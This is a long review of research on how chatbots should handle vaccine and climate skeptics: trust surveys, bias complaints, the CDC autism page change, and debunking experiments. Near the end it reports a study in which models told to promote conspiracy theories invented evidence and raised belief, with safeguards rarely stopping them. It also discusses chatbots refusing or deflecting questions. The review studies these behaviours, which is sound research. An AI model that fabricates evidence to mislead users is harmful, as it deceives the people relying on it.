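Users can also tell a chatbot which sources to use. Consumer Reports advises limiting it to major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. That is good advice for most health questions, but many skeptics would reject at least one of these sources, and the sources no longer agree on autism.

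### Trust in chatbots compared with other sources

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults on how much they trusted information from six sources. Each person rated all six sources on two topics, so about 640 people rated chatbots on each topic.

On climate change, 70% of people in the sample trusted chatbots at least somewhat, and on health 67% did. On both topics, they trusted experts and online search more than chatbots, and social media, newspapers and television less. They trusted friends and family more than chatbots on health but less on climate. A chatbot would therefore gain more trust from the average person in this sample by naming a climate scientist than by linking to a newspaper.

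These figures are probably too high, because the sample included too many weekly chatbot users, who were much more likely to trust chatbots. About 68% of the people Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online study site, used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Adjusting for this difference would lower trust to very roughly 60% on climate and 57% on health.

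Political leaning made no detectable difference to trust in chatbots on either topic. People further to the right were slightly more likely to trust chatbots about elections and legal matters. That is mildly encouraging, but politics is only a rough guide to who distrusts scientists. Enock and Margetts did not report whether people who distrust climate experts also distrust chatbots, but researchers could check, since the same people rated both and the data are public.

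American results look very different. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people about political information, not health or climate. The survey counted people as trusting a source if they trusted it "most of the time" or "just about always".

| Source | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Almost never trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
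| Traditional media | 37% | More than half | About a quarter | 21% |
| Social media | 20% | About 20% | About 20% | 30% |
| AI chatbots | 12% | About 10% | About 10% | More than half |

Much of the gap between the countries comes from which answers the researchers counted as trust. In the UK survey, 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat about elections, but only 16% trusted them "very much", which is close to the American 12%. However, Britons ranked chatbots above newspapers and television, while Americans ranked them well below.

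Americans' trust in traditional media splits sharply by party, but their trust in chatbots so far does not. If chatbots become known for repeating what newspapers report, Republicans might come to see them the way they see newspapers. But more Republicans trust traditional media than trust chatbots, so a link to a news report could still make an answer more credible to some of them.

### The complaint that chatbots favor left-leaning sources

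Some conservatives already see chatbots as an extension of the liberal press. Fox News reports on tests by the Media Research Center, a right-leaning media watchdog. The group says that in January ChatGPT insisted the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had not been assassinated. It also objected that Claude rejected building the First Amendment directly into AI policies.

Fox News describes a similar test about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Fox News had just reported on his old Reddit posts. Asked for the latest major developments, Gemini listed four favorable ones and then mentioned "scrutiny" of Platner's past. ChatGPT mentioned the posts fourth and linked to a local newspaper article behind a paywall. Claude cited an older Fox News report but not the new one. Dan Schneider of the MRC noted that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, did credit Fox News.

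Tests like these can show that a chatbot made a particular mistake or left something out, but not how often that happens, because critics chose the questions and published the answers that bothered them. They also can't show that politics was the cause. A model whose training ended before Kirk's death in September 2025 would get that question wrong unless it searched the web, regardless of its sources. The Platner test did not include a Republican with a comparable scandal, and a story only days old may not have reached every search index.

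A better test would repeatedly ask matched questions about both parties and use news-outlet ratings that both sides accept. It would also compare the chatbot's citations with the mix of articles available. If outlets rated as left-leaning published three-quarters of the articles on a subject, a chatbot that picked articles at random would cite those outlets three-quarters of the time.

Schneider says "research from international scientists" confirms the reliance on left-wing media, but Fox News does not identify the research. In the slant ratings, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all models leaned toward Democratic views. This gives the complaint some support, although the raters were judging answers rather than sources.

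Fox News also points to a 2024 deal that let OpenAI train on the archives of *The Atlantic*. The magazine's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, said it wanted to shape the industry "based on our values". A skeptic could reasonably find that remark suspicious. But one magazine is a very small part of a model's training data, so the deal probably has little effect on answers about vaccines. Google told Fox News that Gemini is designed to give neutral responses.

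None of these examples concern vaccines or climate change. They could still affect trust on those topics, because accusing ChatGPT of bias against people's own party made it less persuasive even when its answers were truthful.

### Putting an agency's name on the chatbot

The WHO presented its chatbot, Florence, as a digital health worker. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) analyzed a survey from early 2023 in which 416 Americans talked to Florence for at least five minutes and asked it three set questions about COVID-19 vaccines. The participants then rated Florence, the WHO and their own willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine or booster.

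People who found Florence competent and caring also tended to think the WHO listened to the public (standardized associations of 0.46 and 0.38, where 0 means no association). Those who thought the WHO listened were more willing to get vaccinated (0.55).

These are correlations, and the most obvious explanation is prior trust. Someone who already liked the WHO would probably rate its chatbot well, think it listens and want the vaccine, even if the conversation changed nothing. Lan and colleagues didn't measure what people thought of the WHO beforehand. They also had no version of Florence without the WHO's name, so the survey can't show whether the name helped or hurt.

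Only 67 participants had never had a COVID-19 vaccine. The association between seeing the WHO as a good listener and wanting a vaccine did not differ detectably in this group, but the group was too small to rule out a sizable difference. Many of these participants may not have been skeptics.

Distrust of a chatbot may spread to the institution behind it. Among people who felt little personal stake in COVID-19 misinformation, those who worried about the privacy and security of Florence, the WHO's chatbot, had a somewhat lower opinion of how well the WHO listens. There was no detectable association among people who felt a large stake. The difference was small, and the influence could also run the other way, with people who dislike the WHO worrying more about giving it their data.

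Lan and colleagues suggest that future trials vary how a chatbot labels its sources. The simplest version would give everyone the same answers, but attribute them to the WHO for some people and to a hospital or no source for others. It would then compare responses between people who trusted the WHO more or less beforehand.

### When the authorities disagree

Until November 19, 2025, the CDC's page on autism and vaccines opened with the statement that studies had shown no link, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* (2025). In the replacement, the CDC described the evidence as incomplete and also wrote that health authorities had "ignored" studies supporting a link, and that federal agencies had spread the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy".

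That is close to what many vaccine skeptics had long suspected, and it now came from the CDC, an agency they distrusted. Skeptics who had dismissed the agency as unreliable could now cite it, and people who had always cited it had to explain why it was wrong.

The CDC's rewritten page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to the footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Two chatbots could link to this page and give opposite accounts of the agency's position if one relied on the heading and the other on the text below it.

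The health department said the change to the CDC website reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", KVIA reported. But several CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees in the department had made the change without input from the relevant agency staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*).

More than 60 organizations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied in a joint statement that researchers had studied the question for over 25 years and all reached the same conclusion, according to ABC 17 News. The academy cited more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people, Good Morning America reported. Officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii rejected the new wording too, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change With False Information* (2025).

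The joint statement is too sweeping for vaccines other than MMR. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 still found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis shot, so a chatbot that quoted the statement would give skeptics an easy point to attack.

Citing the CDC can now also put off people who trust scientists. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* quotes a researcher who expected more unreliable statements from "the junta that took over" the agency. Official recommendations can also change after a chatbot is trained. KFF reports that a federal judge temporarily suspended the appointments of 13 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, along with recent changes to the childhood schedule.

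The new page does not seem to have changed public opinion much. By April 2025, 63% of adults had already heard the autism claim, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025). In a survey of 30,288 adults that began a month after the change, 26.6% thought childhood vaccines were probably or definitely a risk factor for autism, according to Psychiatric News' *Autism Misinformation Remains Prevalent* (2026). KFF's polls on MMR found similar results before and after the change. These numbers can't rule out that people who already leaned toward the claim became surer of it.

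ChatGPT doesn't seem to have followed the CDC either. Before the change, GPT-4, an older model, told researchers there was "no credible scientific evidence" of a link, according to Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. Eleven months after the change, ChatGPT still gave Ross a direct answer on the measles vaccine and autism. But the rewritten page focuses on the vaccines babies get in their first year, and a question about those would have been a harder test of which authority the chatbot follows.

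### A chatbot limited to government sources

The White House launched its chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day of the launch, Kennedy told an audience that officials who tell Americans to defer to experts would "never ever again" be able to dominate them, because people could ask AI instead. America.gov is poorly suited to making people less dependent on officials, since it can only report what officials have published.

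Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics and found that it got some things right and others wrong. A chatbot with this design can't be more reliable than the pages it draws on. Even a perfect summary of the CDC's autism page would leave a parent thinking that whether vaccines cause autism is a much more open question than the research suggests.

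Its handling of politics was even less consistent. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that developers built the chatbot with help from Gemini and Grok, and that it at first contradicted President Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot soon stopped answering some questions on those subjects but kept debunking other claims by Trump. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals.

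The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. No survey seems to have measured whether it reduced users' trust in the chatbot, but the people most likely to suspect a cover-up in this case were Trump's critics. Who distrusts official sources depends partly on who is in office, so a chatbot that always defers to the government would lose the trust of a different group after each change of power.

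### Showing the studies instead

A chatbot could leave the agencies out and describe the research. The table shows four ways to support the statement that MMR does not cause autism, using a real Danish study from 2002. The wording of the examples is invented.

| What the chatbot gives | Example | What a skeptic could still object |
|---|---|---|
| An authority | "Health authorities have found no link." | The CDC's own page disputes that. |
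| A study | "A study of about 537,000 Danish children found no link." | You picked a study that suits you. |
| The method | "It compared children who had the MMR vaccine with children who had not. The vaccinated children were no more likely to have autism." | Denmark's vaccine schedule is different from ours. |
| The funding | "A Danish research foundation, an autism charity and the CDC helped pay for it." | So the CDC paid for it. |

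Each step answers one objection and raises another, but the later objections are easier to discuss. "I don't trust the CDC" tends to end the conversation, while the point about Denmark's schedule, which the CDC's page also makes, can be answered. Both groups of children lived under that schedule, so it can't easily explain why their autism rates were similar, though it does limit what the study can show about the full American schedule.

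The effect of disclosing the funding is harder to predict than that of any other step. Disclosure should reassure people who worry mainly about drug companies, since none are on the list, but it could confirm the suspicions of people who worry about the CDC. Hiding the funding would be worse if they found out later.

Studies alone don't settle an argument, though, because the rewritten CDC page cites plenty of them. One is a large Danish study of aluminum in vaccines, which found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders overall. From its supplementary material, the page picks out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminum among children born between 2007 and 2018. A large study makes many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the usual threshold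 for significance. A chatbot that only listed studies would leave readers to work this out for themselves.

The references also have to be real, because a skeptic who looks up a study and finds that it doesn't exist has a good reason to distrust the whole answer. According to epocrates, the chatbots' citations in the BMJ Open audit were typically only 40% complete, and none of the chatbots produced a fully accurate reference list. That was in February 2025, and newer models that search the web probably do much better.

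This evidence doesn't show whether skeptics trust an answer more when it describes the studies rather than naming an agency. An experiment could show people the four versions in the table and compare those who distrust the CDC with those who don't. It should also check what they believe afterward, because a reader could find an answer more open and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Citing sources that skeptics trust

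Another option is to cite someone the skeptic already trusts. In 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues reported that unvaccinated Republicans were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after seeing Republican politicians endorse it than after seeing Democrats do so. In 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of misinformation about climate change were most persuasive when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest.

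Both experiments sorted people by party, not by distrust of science, and neither involved a chatbot. A politician's endorsement also signals to people what others like them do, which a chatbot's mention of that politician might not.

Tailoring sources to each user also carries a risk. The chatbot would have to guess the user's politics, and two friends who compared answers might find that it had quoted a Republican senator to one and the WHO to the other. Each would then have some reason to think it was trying to manage them. A chatbot could avoid this by giving everyone the same mix, such as a description of the main studies and a statement from a doctor who is also a Republican politician.

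## What happens when a chatbot answers skeptics with evidence

A chatbot can answer a skeptic's question and discuss the evidence instead of refusing or deferring to an authority. Researchers have tested this on conspiracy believers and vaccine-hesitant people, so there is more direct evidence on it than on refusals. These conversations usually make people somewhat less sure of a false belief. It is much less clear whether the conversations make people trust the chatbot, because most of the researchers asked about trust only before the conversation, if at all. None of them compared answering with refusing.

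### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and ran two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Both followed the same steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, along with the evidence that had persuaded them.
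2. The model condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of at least 50.
3. Some participants, chosen at random, then discussed the theory with the model for three rounds. The model had their reasons and their rating, and instructions to argue against the theory. The others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.
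4. Everyone rated the sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the others. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. These figures describe how sure people were, not how many changed their minds. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others.

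The change also lasted. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, they found no significant return to the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original rating, the effect would have been 12.7 points, compared with 16.8 points right after the conversation.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 of them true and one misleading. A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The conversation did not significantly reduce their belief in it, which is encouraging, though this group was very small.

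### Why the conversations work

Belief may fall because people defer to a machine they see as neutral, or because they enjoy a patient, friendly conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested such explanations in *Just the Facts* (2026) by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in the main versions. A total of 1,290 believers tried these versions and two others that changed only how the researchers measured belief.

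| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that made a clear difference. In that version the model still said the theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and metaphors. The version that informed without trying to persuade is the closest to how companies want their chatbots to behave, and it worked about as well as the original.

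This gives some reason to doubt that answers like "Health authorities say that MMR does not cause autism" work, since they also state a conclusion without its grounds. But the model cited experts less often when it couldn't use facts, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well an appeal to experts works on its own.

The warning about the AI's aim seems to have done little harm, although the 2026 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points and may have missed a modest effect. By contrast, telling people that ChatGPT favored the party they opposed made it clearly less persuasive, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that this also made them less willing to have another such conversation. Skeptics may accept a chatbot that openly disagrees with them but not one they think is working for the other side.

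A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a full conversation is necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message, and 1.4 points after a chat about something else. A good first answer may therefore produce most of the effect, which matters because many parents will ask a chatbot only one question. However, the participants had already written down their reasons, so the single message could address them. A parent who types "do vaccines cause autism?" gives the chatbot nothing specific to respond to.

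### People who distrust AI or institutions

People who trusted AI less still changed their minds, but by less. Costello and colleagues combined three of their experiments, with 2,594 people, and found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the effect. Among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did.

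In the 2024 experiments, people with more trust in institutions changed their beliefs more, and in the second experiment this trust explained more of the variation between people than anything else Costello and colleagues examined. Skeptics would therefore probably change their beliefs less than the average participant. Even so, the researchers estimated that the conversation reduced belief by 7 to 21 points in every subgroup they looked at.

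These results concern people's trust before the conversation. They show that a chatbot can persuade people who distrust it, but not that those people trust it more afterward. Someone might accept that one claim was wrong and still think the company behind the chatbot hides things.

Some participants did sound persuaded. One, who had been discussing the Illuminati, told the model that this was "the very first time" anyone's response had made logical sense to them. Riccardo, the Italian father with doubts about vaccines, felt the opposite after his meeting with the health manager. But we can't tell from one grateful comment how common the participant's reaction was.

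A study of COVID-19 conspiracy theories got closer to measuring trust. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had believers debate a theory with a chatbot. They told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The model and its instructions were the same in both groups.

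Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI also rated their partner as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, and as somewhat more of a threat to their freedom. Participants gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called the chatbot biased because it had disagreed with them, but it argued against everyone, so this can't easily explain the gap in ratings between the groups.

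This counts against the idea that skeptics will listen to a machine because it seems impartial. However, the imaginary humans were students and journalists, not the health officials whom many skeptics distrust.

The result also conflicts with an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories in general. According to Ballot and colleagues, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the conversations equally effective under either label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sources when their own health is at stake, or that the public has become warier of AI, but neither explanation has been tested. They also excluded 87 people who suspected that their supposedly human partner wasn't human, although these people differed little from those who stayed.

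### Trials with people who hesitate about vaccines

Getting someone to doubt a conspiracy theory is different from getting them to vaccinate a child. The best test of getting parents to vaccinate is *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), a University of Pennsylvania trial that *JAMA Network Open* published in June 2026. The trial recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer, but had not had it as far as the parents knew. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

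The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One read a government health agency's material on the vaccine for at least three minutes. Two groups spent at least three minutes talking to a GPT-4o chatbot that encouraged vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and kept its messages to three sentences for the other. The last group had no material to read and no chatbot to talk to.

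Compared with getting nothing, all three approaches made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate. The government material raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the government material still had a detectable effect, which had shrunk to 0.17. None of the approaches increased the number of parents who reported having vaccinated their child.

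So the chatbots worked better than saying nothing, at least briefly, but no better than a well-written web page. This complicates the case against referring people elsewhere, because little might be lost if a chatbot declined to answer but sent a parent to a good page and the parent read it carefully. Careful reading is a lot to expect, though, since the trial required three minutes of it. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal also asked whether every hesitant parent would spend that long on the CDC's website.

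The success of the government material also shows that an agency's name doesn't put off every hesitant parent. But about half of these parents had been vaccinated against COVID-19 themselves, so many were probably undecided rather than hostile to health agencies. HPV vaccination is less politically divisive than COVID-19 vaccination, and the trial took place in spring 2025, before the CDC rewrote its page on autism.

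Sehgal and colleagues asked about trust in AI and public health institutions at the start but did not report whether it changed. The dropout rates hint at how parents felt. About 11% of those assigned to a chatbot began that part of the study but left before answering the question about vaccination, compared with about 3% of the other parents. Those who left the chatbot groups may have disliked the chatbot, run into technical problems or got bored. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines on average, so the chatbot may have lost some of the people it was most important to reach.

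Two other HPV trials that Sehgal and colleagues describe had better results. In an American trial, a chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and answered the questions in the same session. In a Chinese trial, parents who could use a chatbot at any time for two weeks were much more likely to book or get the vaccine for their child than parents who received nothing. Having a chatbot available when a question comes up may matter more than a single three-minute conversation, though the Chinese trial was an easier test because it compared the chatbot with nothing.

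A trial in Hong Kong measured participants' trust in the government afterward, but not their trust in the chatbot. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 177 adults who had avoided COVID-19 vaccines or taken them only because of a mandate. About half took a five-week online course with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counseling method that draws out people's own reasons to change instead of arguing with them. The rest received weekly links to government websites.

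The course had no significant effect on vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome. Trust in the government's vaccine information rose from 41 to 56 out of 100 in the course group and from 42 to 44 in the other group. The difference was barely significant, and three months later it had shrunk to about two points. The course also included a lesson on what the government had done about COVID-19, so the chatbot may not have caused the increase.

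Some participants in Hong Kong said the course had answered their concerns but that they still saw no need for another dose, because the worst of the pandemic was over. A chatbot could answer every question about safety convincingly and still not change what such people do, because distrust is not the only thing stopping them.

### Disliking the conversation and changing anyway

Satisfaction can also move in the opposite direction from belief. In the winter of 2021–2022, Chen, Shao and colleagues asked 3,290 people to talk to GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement (*Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups*, 2024).

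On five-point scales, the quarter of participants who least accepted the facts of climate change rated their satisfaction about 0.4 points lower than other participants did, and their willingness to recommend the chatbot about 0.7 points lower. Yet their views moved 0.2 points further toward accepting climate change than other participants' views did.

Part of that shift may be regression to the mean. People who score unusually low on a survey by chance, perhaps because they misread a question, tend to score closer to the average next time, whatever happens in between. Chen and colleagues don't describe a comparison group that talked about something else, so nobody can say how much of the shift GPT-3 caused. People who already accepted climate change also had less room to move up the scale.

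On climate change, GPT-3 was more likely to give links to doubters than to other people. On Black Lives Matter, it was more likely to give the movement's opponents opinions without reasons, and in one typical reply it said it would be better not to talk about the subject. The gap in satisfaction was larger on that topic (0.54 points against 0.42), and the extra shift in attitudes was smaller (0.12 against 0.20). This fits the idea that people like a chatbot less, and are less persuaded by it, when it withholds reasons. But people may react differently to a racial justice movement than to climate science for many other reasons.

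A later study with a newer model found a similar split. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 937 US adults use ChatGPT to look up one of six topics, including COVID-19 vaccines and climate change. When ChatGPT used more complex language, people rated its answers lower and found it less likable and less intelligent. But they ended up more supportive of vaccination and more worried about climate change, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier attitudes.

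The researchers also measured trustworthiness, but they don't list it among the ratings that were lower. So people may find a detailed answer tedious without trusting it less. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers didn't control how complex the answers were. Users who asked ChatGPT for sources or step-by-step reasoning got more complex language, and they may already have been more open to evidence. The study also didn't report separate results for skeptics.

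### When trust in AI falls

The clearest sign that a chatbot can do some good and still lose trust comes from an experiment on political discussion. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a policy issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot belonged to the participant's party and whether it agreed with them.

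The table compares three versions against a chatbot that belonged to the participant's party and agreed. Polarization here means how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Chatbot's role | Polarization | Satisfaction | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | -3.1 | -0.80 | -0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | -5.3 | -0.28 | -0.45 |
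| Other party, disagrees | -3.0 | -0.71 | -0.26 |

People trusted AI least after talking to a chatbot that broke with its supposed party, but those conversations also reduced polarization the most. (The effect in the bottom row disappeared among people who had understood the chatbot's position.) Participants' own opinions on the issue didn't change, and most of the effects on polarization were gone a month later.

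The table also shows why satisfaction is a poor substitute for trust. People were more satisfied with an opponent who agreed with them than with one who disagreed, but they trusted AI less afterward. Perhaps a Republican who sounds like a Democrat seems fake, even when the conversation is pleasant.

All these figures are relative to a chatbot that agreed, so agreement might have raised trust rather than disagreement lowering it. If so, skeptics might come to trust a chatbot most when it confirms their mistakes. Kim and colleagues also hadn't planned the trust comparison in advance, and their chatbots discussed policy in a partisan role. Skeptics might trust a chatbot more if it explained vaccine studies without claiming to belong to any party.

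### Backfire, and the people who don't move

One argument against debating skeptics is the backfire effect, in which correcting a false claim makes people believe it more strongly. Chen and colleagues write that giving facts to people with minority opinions often backfires, but they didn't test this, and their own participants' views shifted in the opposite direction.

The idea that corrections can backfire became popular after a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which correcting a claim about weapons in Iraq strengthened conservatives' belief in it. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported finding no reliable backfire effect after testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. Older corrections of misinformation mostly made people's beliefs slightly more accurate.

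In 2014, Nyhan and colleagues reported a more worrying result about the MMR vaccine. In their study, CDC information refuting the vaccine's link with autism made parents less likely to believe in the link, but it also made the parents who were most negative about vaccines less likely to intend to vaccinate a future child. Those parents may have accepted the correction and then thought of other objections. This is another case where behavior didn't follow belief, rather than a backfire in belief. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask parents what else worries them.

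In the conversation experiments, average belief fell even among people who had been almost certain of their theory. A few people could have become more convinced even though the average fell, but there is no sign that this was common. If skeptics react badly to correction, they seem more likely to dislike the chatbot than to believe the claim more strongly.

A much more common problem is that people's beliefs barely change. After a full conversation with GPT-5.2, 77% of those who had leaned toward their theory had not crossed to the other side of the scale, and the average belief was still 66 out of 100. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was only about six points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

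People who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak also changed their minds less. Poor answers may do lasting harm, because someone who has heard only "the science is settled" may assume that the other side has nothing better. But it could equally be that stubborn people find every counterargument weak. Costello and colleagues measured both things in the same people without changing either, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

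The most committed skeptics may not have taken part. Nearly all the participants in the American experiments were people who do online surveys for money, and the researchers didn't recruit activists or members of conspiracy groups. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to debate a chatbot. This limits what a public campaign could achieve, but it matters less for a parent who asks a chatbot whether MMR causes autism, because that parent has already started the conversation.

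## Weighing prevented harm against lost trust

A refusal can prevent harm by keeping a false or dangerous answer from someone who would have acted on it. It can also reduce that person's trust and send them to a worse source. No study seems to have measured both effects together, and none of the studies in this section measured how skeptics reacted to a refusal on vaccines or climate change. The evidence comes from experiments with people unsure about a conspiracy theory, from general samples of Americans, and, by analogy, from research on web searches and the removal of social media posts.

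### The case for refusing

A chatbot that gets a dose wrong could poison a sick child. Doctors sometimes give vitamin A to children with measles, for example, but too much of it is toxic. KFF warns in *AI Health Tools Raise Safety Concerns* that even products built for health questions, such as ChatGPT Health, may give dangerous advice. That risk is a good reason for care with doses and treatments, but a weaker reason to refuse questions such as whether MMR causes autism, since BMJ Group reports that the audited chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

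A bigger worry is that chatbots can produce persuasive falsehoods for huge numbers of people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how persuasive these are in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, so the participants were more like KFF's "mixed middle" than committed believers. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again.

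When the standard version of GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points if the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 points if the chatbot argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. OpenAI's safeguards rarely stopped the model, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99.

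The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by just 4.55 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 10.98. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, GPT-4o made no real attempt, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15%, which partly explains why the overall increase was small.

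The 4.55 points that remained show that a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) gives a newspaper example. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine and that the CDC was investigating. The headline was accurate but implied a cause nobody had established, and the story became the most shared on Facebook in early 2021.

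In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote the theory and again let them invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | -14.0 |

GPT-5.2, the safest of the four models, argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. So it protected people mostly by giving them accurate information, and occasionally by refusing. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

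Users' trust would not have warned them. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot promoted the theory and by 0.37 among people whose chatbot argued against it. They also thought the misleading chatbot had better arguments. (One sentence in the paper, which pools all four experiments, has these ratings the other way around, but it conflicts with the abstract and the discussion and is probably a slip.)

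The study is a strong argument for stopping businesses and campaigners from turning a chatbot into a propagandist. It is a weaker argument for refusing questions, because the researchers, not the participants, told GPT-4o to mislead people. A parent who asks about MMR gives no such instruction. The damage was also reversible. After a second conversation that corrected GPT-4o's false claims, people believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start. But the researchers arranged that correction for everyone immediately, which nobody does outside an experiment.

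A third argument is that engaging with a fringe claim makes it seem legitimate. According to van der Linden and colleagues, people come to believe claims they hear repeatedly, even false ones, and false claims probably do more damage when trustworthy outlets repeat them. Kate FitzGerald of the Queensland University of Technology and her team posed as "casually curious" users and found that many chatbots would not shut down conversations about conspiracy theories and that some encouraged them.

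This argument works better for obscure claims than for famous ones. Belief grows most over the first few times someone hears a claim. Most American adults have already heard the claim that vaccines cause autism, and a parent who asks about it certainly has. A chatbot can also avoid encouraging a theory without refusing to discuss it.

### The case for answering

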